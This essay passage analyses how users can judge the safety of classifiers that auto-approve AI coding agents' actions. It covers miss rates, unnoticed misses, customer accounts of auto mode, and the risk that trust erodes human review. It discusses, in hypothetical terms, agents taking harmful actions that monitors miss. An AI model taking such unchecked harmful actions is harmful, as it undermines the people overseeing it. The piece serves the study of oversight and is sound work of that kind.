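Suppose a user's agent proposes 1,000 actions that go to the classifier, and one of them, on average, is harmful. A classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions will produce an average of 0.17 misses. The chance of no misses is e^−0.17, or about 84%. For a classifier that misses 50%, the chance is e^−0.5, or about 61%.

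A clean record is therefore only 1.4 times as likely with the better classifier as with the worse one. A user who initially thought they were equally likely to have either should be 58% confident, after seeing a clean record, that they have the better one. Even a program that approved everything would have a clean record 37% of the time, because sometimes the agent would propose nothing harmful.

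The user's experience is even less informative if some misses go unnoticed. If users discover one miss in four, they will see no misses 96% of the time with the better classifier and 88% of the time with the worse one. They learn a good deal more about false blocks from the same 1,000 actions, because a false-positive rate of 0.4% produces about four and a rate of 2% produces about 20. After a few weeks, a user may be able to judge how annoying the classifier is but still have almost no evidence of how safe it is.

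Luck can also lead people who use the same classifier to trust it differently. Among 100 users of the classifier with the 17% miss rate, about 16 would have at least one miss in their 1,000 actions and 84 would have none. If everyone noticed their own misses, the 16 might abandon the classifier and the 84 might recommend it, although its miss rate was the same for all of them. Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the influences on trust, and people in either group would pass on their stories without the number of actions they were based on.

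Pooling the records of 1,000 such users would remove most of the effect of luck. Their million actions would include about 1,000 harmful ones, and the two classifiers would miss about 170 and 500 of them, a gap that would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

But pooling doesn't correct for unnoticed misses. If users report 42 misses, the miss rate could be 17% with one miss in four discovered, or 50% with about one in twelve discovered. Adding more users would make the count more precise but wouldn't settle which is right. Somebody has to measure the share of misses discovered, for example by auditing a random sample of allowed actions. Usually only the vendor or a large employer has the records to do this, so individual users depend on what those organizations publish.

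### Reliance grows with experience

The earlier figures on experienced users come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions through Claude Code and the company's API. Experienced users approved everything automatically about twice as often as new users. According to Blockchain News, they also interrupted the agent nearly twice as often per turn (the agent's work in response to one user message).

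The extra interruptions don't necessarily mean that users are watching more closely. Users who no longer approve each action can't refuse one at a prompt, so interrupting is their main way to object. Their turns may also be longer, which would give them more chances to interrupt each one. If turns were twice as long, interruptions per minute would hardly have changed. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

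*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also reports that in the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic interprets this as a "steady accumulation of trust" (quoted from The Greek Courier's 2026 reproduction of the text), but acknowledges that part of the increase may come from users changing a default that required manual approval. Trust could also accumulate steadily if people grew more comfortable after each session without visible damage, even though they learned little about the risk from those sessions.

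The study appeared in February, a month before auto mode launched, so it measures reliance on the agent rather than on the classifier. Experience with agents doesn't necessarily make someone better at supervising them. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between how much participants had used such tools and how many hidden defects they caught.

The broadest usage figure for a classifier comes from OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review accounts for a growing majority of internal Codex Desktop tokens, and that this increased their confidence in making it more widely available. But a minority of users could produce most of the tokens. If 20% of users chose Auto-review and each used five times as many tokens as the others, they would account for 56% of the total. Such a gap is plausible because long unattended tasks use many tokens and benefit most from fewer interruptions.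 Auto-review would also be attractive whatever its miss rate, because sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

### Three customers of auto mode

Anthropic published *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) on the day it announced that auto mode would become the default. Vorwerck interviewed staff at the self-driving technology company Nuro, the payroll company Gusto, and the healthcare technology company Garner Health. Anthropic chose these customers, so their satisfaction isn't representative.

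Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, was building a similar tool before auto mode came out. It sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He dropped the project and now uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once. One of his agents ran from 10 pm to 5 am and produced three pull requests.

Vorwerck takes the blocks in about 10% of Gusto's sessions as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but the percentage would be the same if every block were a mistake. Martin Emde, who works on Gusto's AI tools, says the team can see that auto mode blocks at the right time. He is judging only the blocks, and none of the three accounts includes a miss rate or describes a search for risky actions that the classifier allowed.

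Emde has started 2,425 sessions since December, some of them before auto mode existed. If 1,000 of those sessions ran in auto mode with 50 classified actions each, and one action in 1,000 was harmful, the classifier would have checked about 50 harmful actions. It would have missed eight or nine of them at a 17% miss rate, or 25 at a 50% miss rate. A heavy user could tell those two rates apart from their own record, but only if they found out about the misses.

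Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, according to Anthropic. An administrator made that decision, so it doesn't show that each employee judged the classifier to be safe.

The accounts are more informative about which actions people still won't leave to the classifier. Zhou returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks every call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using a general-purpose agent, similarly found that their trust depended on whether an action was irreversible and whether outsiders would see it. People set these limits according to the possible damage rather than the classifier's accuracy, which is sensible when nobody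 knows its miss rate for each kind of action.

### Giving users better evidence

Giving a reason for each block helps users tell whether the block was correct or caused by a missing setting. Kunsman said that when auto mode stopped him, the explanation made sense because the agent had drifted from his request. Lee and See distinguish information about a system's performance from information about how it works, and report that trust based on several kinds of information tends to be more stable. But a classifier can give a convincing reason for a wrong decision, and it doesn't explain the actions it allows. In most sessions, Claude Code now sends the agent only a fixed refusal, so users who see only what the agent sees don't get a reason.

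Error rates are more useful when developers also describe the workload they were measured on. Someone whose agent cancels jobs on a shared cluster should give more weight to Ji and colleagues' results than to auto mode's 89% catch rate on the blatant commands in the tester study. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites earlier work in which feedback about a system's limitations and typical errors helped people avoid both overreliance and disuse. It also cites evidence that people rely less on a system after seeing it make mistakes. A list of failures that omits how many actions the classifier judged could therefore lead people to abandon a classifier that is better than their alternative.

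Users also need a log of what the classifier allowed, because a list of denials only helps them find false blocks. The log could show each allowed action with its effects, such as the files it deleted and the addresses it contacted. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can observe and review, and that activity they can't see remains unclear to them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, points out that when a record contains only "accept" or "reject", nobody can tell whether an approval was considered or given without review. Magnussen attributes much of Garner Health's confidence to telemetry, the automatic recording of how people use the agents, although he doesn't describe what it records.

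Planted test cases help a team notice a failing classifier, and they could inform its users too. In the clean-record example, one classifier would catch about 42 of 50 planted cases and the other about 25, which is enough to tell them apart. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a user would need about 50,000 actions in ordinary use to encounter 50 harmful ones, and would still have to notice the misses. A team could show its developers the latest test result next to the setting that turns the classifier on, along with the kinds of harm the test left out.

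Feedback on hidden mistakes may also improve people's own checking. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they began three more. The share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Every group received the feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the gain. Participants' average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, so confidence ratings alone would not have revealed the improvement.

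### The case against relying more

A critic could reply that any growth in reliance is a risk while misses remain unseen, because people who trust a classifier more can end up checking it less, which makes its record look better. Suppose a classifier allows 20 harmful actions a month, and people check half of all allowed actions closely enough to recognize harm, so they find about 10. If they come to trust the classifier and check only a tenth, they find about 2, even though the classifier hasn't improved. The lower count then seems to justify checking even less.

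People may also lose the ability to check agents' actions themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers take shortcuts when supervising coding agents, such as assuming an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. If that is common, a team that later discovers its classifier has a high miss rate may struggle to return to human review.

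The usual answer is that people switch checks off when they become tedious. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who accepted the risk of approving everything to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Kunsman wanted the pace of working without checks and chose auto mode as the safer way to get it. For such users, relying on the classifier is an improvement over working without checks if the work stays the same.

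People often give agents more work once they have a classifier. Zhou says only auto mode makes his overnight runs possible, and Magnussen says much the same about Garner Health's standard development process. If a user who previously had no checks adopts a classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions, the agent can do almost six times as much equally risky work before the expected number of harmful actions that run returns to its old level. If the classifier misses 81%, the agent can do only 23% more. A user who doesn't know which miss rate is closer for their own tasks can't tell how much work they can add before they expect more harmful actions than they had without the classifier.
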